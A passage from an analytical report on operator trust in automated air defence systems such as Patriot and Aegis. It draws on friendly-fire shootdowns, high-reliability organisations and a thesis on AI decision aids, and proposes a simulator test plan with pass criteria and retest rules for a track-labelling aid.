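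The gap is large enough to matter, but the comparison covers only time spent and doesn't count errors. Hawley and colleagues don't claim that either the Israeli or the air traffic figure is the right one. Israeli officers also had to pass regular practical examinations and lost their alert status if they failed, which may have helped as much as the extra months.

Longer training means a force needs more people, unless they stay in the job longer. Suppose operators spend three years in a Patriot post, including training, and a force needs ten qualified operators at any time. With eight months of training, it needs 13 people. With 31 months, it needs 72, because each is qualified for only the last five months. If they stayed for ten years with the same training, 14 would be enough. Hawley and colleagues point to the Army's warrant officer pilots, who keep flying while other officers move into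 staff work and command. A similar career for Patriot operators would probably build more expertise than a longer course followed by an early transfer.

### Army and Navy practice

Kahn and colleagues use Patriot and Aegis to argue that two services can run similar technology very differently. The Army set Patriot to fire automatically by default and trained its crews to trust the system, while the Navy relied more on human decisions. An Aegis engagement involved several qualified sailors, who could identify a track manually even when the system was in an automatic mode. The Navy taught them that the equipment could fail and that the responsibility was theirs.

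The paper concludes that organisations can build in a bias towards the machine or towards the person, but that neither choice removes the risk, since the Army had the 2003 shootdowns and the Navy had the Vincennes. The accidents support this modest conclusion, because one failure is enough to prove that an approach can fail.

These accidents can't show which approach is safer. If each service had suffered one such accident while observing the same number of friendly aircraft, the data would be compatible with either service's true accident rate being nearly 80 times the other's. Nobody has published how many friendly aircraft each service's crews observed. The accidents also happened 15 years apart, one at sea during a gun battle and the others in a land campaign under crowded skies. Any of these differences could matter more than the services' attitudes to automation.

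The USS Gettysburg shot down a friendly jet a month after the paper appeared. The crew believed their IFF was working, although Navy training had warned since at least 1991 that it might not be. Doctrine that tells crews to question their systems evidently doesn't guarantee that they will do so on watch. The case also makes it harder to describe over-reliance as mainly an Army problem.

Adding people helps only if they check for themselves. If three sailors each have an even chance of noticing a wrong altitude and look independently, at least one will notice it 87.5% of the time. If two of them only repeat what the first one says, as the air defence adviser on the Vincennes repeated others' reports, the chance falls to 50%. A simpler alternative to a larger crew would be to make one existing member responsible for reading out the track's height and speed from the console before any shot,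 which might take three seconds.

According to Hawley and Mares, the Navy concluded after more than ten years of research prompted by the Vincennes that Aegis training should develop flexible decision-making and include whole teams as well as individuals. Airlines' crew resource management similarly teaches crews to use everyone's information and to speak up. Yet investigators of the Gettysburg shootdown found a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser. One ship can't show whether the training was ineffective or this crew had received too little of it, but the Navy can't treat the lesson as permanently learned.

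### High-reliability organisations

Hawley and colleagues want air defence units to behave more like high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous operations for long periods with very few accidents. Their examples are nuclear submarines, air traffic control and aircraft carrier flight decks. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, whose 2001 account they follow, attribute this safety record to five habits: studying small failures, distrusting simple explanations, keeping leaders informed about front-line work, training people to recover from errors, and letting the person who knows most make the decision, whatever their rank.

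Studying small failures is the most useful of these habits for air defence, because real engagements are too rare to teach a battery much. A battery that fires once in a war may still produce wrong labels every week, and each one is a chance to find out what confuses the software. An organisation with this habit would have told the Gettysburg's watch team about the failing IFF.

Deferring to the expert is harder to apply in air defence, because a crew can't work out in 15 seconds who knows most, and the law requires a known chain of command. Crews would have to apply the principle earlier, for example by letting an experienced operator of any rank insist on semi-automatic mode when interference appears.

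The evidence for this approach is weaker than its reputation suggests. Researchers chose these organisations for their good safety records and then looked for what they had in common. To show that the shared habits caused the safety, they would also need to find out how many accident-prone organisations had the same habits. A Patriot battery also can't copy the way air traffic controllers learn constantly from real cases, because a missile crew may never see one. Controllers handle so much traffic that, as one manager told Hawley and colleagues, 99.9% reliability would mean several dozen noticeable incidents every working day.

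The habits of high-reliability organisations may not spread even to units that work closely with them. Research on these organisations began with aircraft carriers, yet the Gettysburg was escorting a carrier when it shot down a US Navy fighter. Hawley and colleagues accept that constant wariness is hard to sustain, and that some high-reliability organisations had to build separate cultures that put them at odds with their parent services. Kahn and colleagues recommend high-reliability principles for organisations that deploy AI, but do not test them in air defence.

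### Peh's strategy for AI-enabled defence

Major Peh Ming Hui's thesis, *Strategy to Improve the Trust Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence*, applies similar ideas to future systems in which an AI aid advises an air defence operator. Its strategy aims for calibrated trust and starts from the environment in which the operator and the aid work. Weather, jamming, military culture and other units all affect how far an operator trusts the advice.

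Peh's list of threat scenarios for planners includes failures of trust as well as enemy weapons such as a hypersonic missile. In one scenario an operator ignores a good aid, in another an operator relies on the aid too much, and in a third the aid's advice contradicts the crew's procedures. These scenarios would be a sensible addition to exercises. In the third, for instance, the aid might recommend holding fire on a target that the crew's drill requires them to engage, and instructors could see which the crew followed and why.

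The remedies fall under three headings: how people perceive the aid, how trustworthy the aid is, and how people and the aid work together. Peh sorts them with a standard American checklist that runs from doctrine and training to personnel and policy. The checklist reduces the risk that a programme will buy a better display without training people to read it. But the proposal reports no trial and doesn't rank the remedies by cost or effect, so it wouldn't help a commander choose between paying for a second sensor and paying for six more months of training.

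Peh also describes the operator and the aid as "teammates". The word suits the goal of dividing work sensibly, but it could mislead a crew. A human colleague who is unsure will usually hesitate or ask a question, whereas a classifier may give a high confidence score to an object unlike anything in its training data.

### Testing the operator and the machine together

Before 2003, nobody had tested whether Patriot operators could catch the software's known mistakes. According to Hawley, Army testers treated soldiers' performance as a support issue, separate from system performance, and often measured it by questionnaire. Operators new to a system are poor judges of it because, as he puts it, they "don't know what they don't know".

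Testing of the equipment was also limited. According to Razin and Alexander, Patriot testing before the invasion of Iraq included a few live shots at aircraft, tens of passes by real aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. Even 500 friendly flight paths without a false alarm would have shown only that the false alarm rate was below about one in 170. A rate just under that limit could still produce almost 250 false alarms over 41,000 sorties.

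A joint test needs crews who already know how to use the new equipment, or it will measure their unfamiliarity, as happened in the Army's 2006 test of new Patriot software. The test results also need to affect the decision to field the system. Hawley reports that the later request to release the Patriot software mostly ignored the human problems the test had revealed.

### A test plan for a new aid

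Suppose the Army wants to field an aid that labels tracks as missiles or friendly aircraft. Twelve trained crews of three use it in a simulator, in semi-automatic mode, under four conditions. Every planted label is "missile", and some are wrong.

| Condition | Right labels per crew | Wrong labels per crew | Right labels in total | Wrong labels in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile raid | 20 | 0 | 240 | 0 |
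| Crowded sky, few missiles | 2 | 10 | 24 | 120 |
| Missiles and aircraft together, with a faulty IFF | 20 | 10 | 240 | 120 |
| Quiet four-hour watch | 1 | 1 | 12 | 12 |

Testers count approving a shot based on a wrong label as misuse, and vetoing a shot based on a correct label as disuse. If time runs out before the crew decides on a real missile, testers record a delay instead, because a faster procedure might fix the problem even if more trust would not. In the condition with the faulty IFF, they also show each crew five missiles that the aid leaves unmarked, to test whether crews stop looking for threats when no alert appears.

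The aid passes on misuse if, in each of the two conditions with 120 wrong labels, the crews approve no more than six of them. Testers could then be 95% confident that the true rate was below 10%. It passes on disuse if, in each of the two conditions with 240 right labels, the crews veto no more than six of them. Testers could then be equally confident that the true rate was below 5%. Crews whose true rate of approving wrong labels was 3% would pass a misuse test about nine times in ten. The operator from the earlier examples, who approves 20% of false alarms and vetoes 5% of real threats, would normally fail both kinds of test, with about 24 wrong approvals in a misuse test and 12 wrong vetoes in a disuse test.

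The limits are illustrative, and a commander might choose others. The calculation treats every decision as independent, although one weak crew could make most of the errors. Testers should therefore report each crew's results and add crews if the results differ widely. The quiet watch has no pass mark because it yields too few cases. Even if all twelve crews rejected the wrong label, the true misuse rate could be as high as 22%.

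Each crew also works through equivalent scenarios without the aid. Half the crews do this before using the aid and half afterwards. The aid should help crews stop more missiles without increasing the number of friendly aircraft they shoot at. Each crew spends one day with the aid and one without, so the test takes 24 simulator days, or about five working weeks, and requires 36 soldiers for two days each.

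Razin and Alexander argue that testers must keep reassessing trust because a system's trustworthiness changes with its users and surroundings. Repeating all 24 days after every software update would be impractical, so the Army needs a rule for deciding what to repeat. Engineers first run the old and new versions on the same library of recorded tracks, sorted by kind. The rule then has three parts:

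- If the error rate for any kind of track rises or falls by at least half, and at least ten labels have changed, crews repeat the conditions in which that kind of track appears.
- If the update changes the display, the default mode or what happens when the crew does nothing, they repeat all four conditions.
- If the battery moves to a new theatre or receives a new radar, they also repeat all four, even if the software is the same.

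The update described earlier raised overall accuracy from 95% to 97%, but it would trigger a retest because errors on low-flying tracks rose from 5% to 20%. The fall in errors on routine tracks, from 5% to about 1%, would also trigger a retest, because crews who had learned to doubt the old routine labels might now veto correct ones.

An urgent software repair can't always wait until crews are retested, as the late patch at Dhahran showed. When a repair is urgent, the Army could install it at once, tell crews which kinds of track it affects, and require an operator's approval for shots at those tracks until the crews have passed the retest. If the affected tracks are ballistic missiles, requiring approval could let some through in a raid, so the commander would have to weigh that risk against the risk of letting the new version fire automatically.
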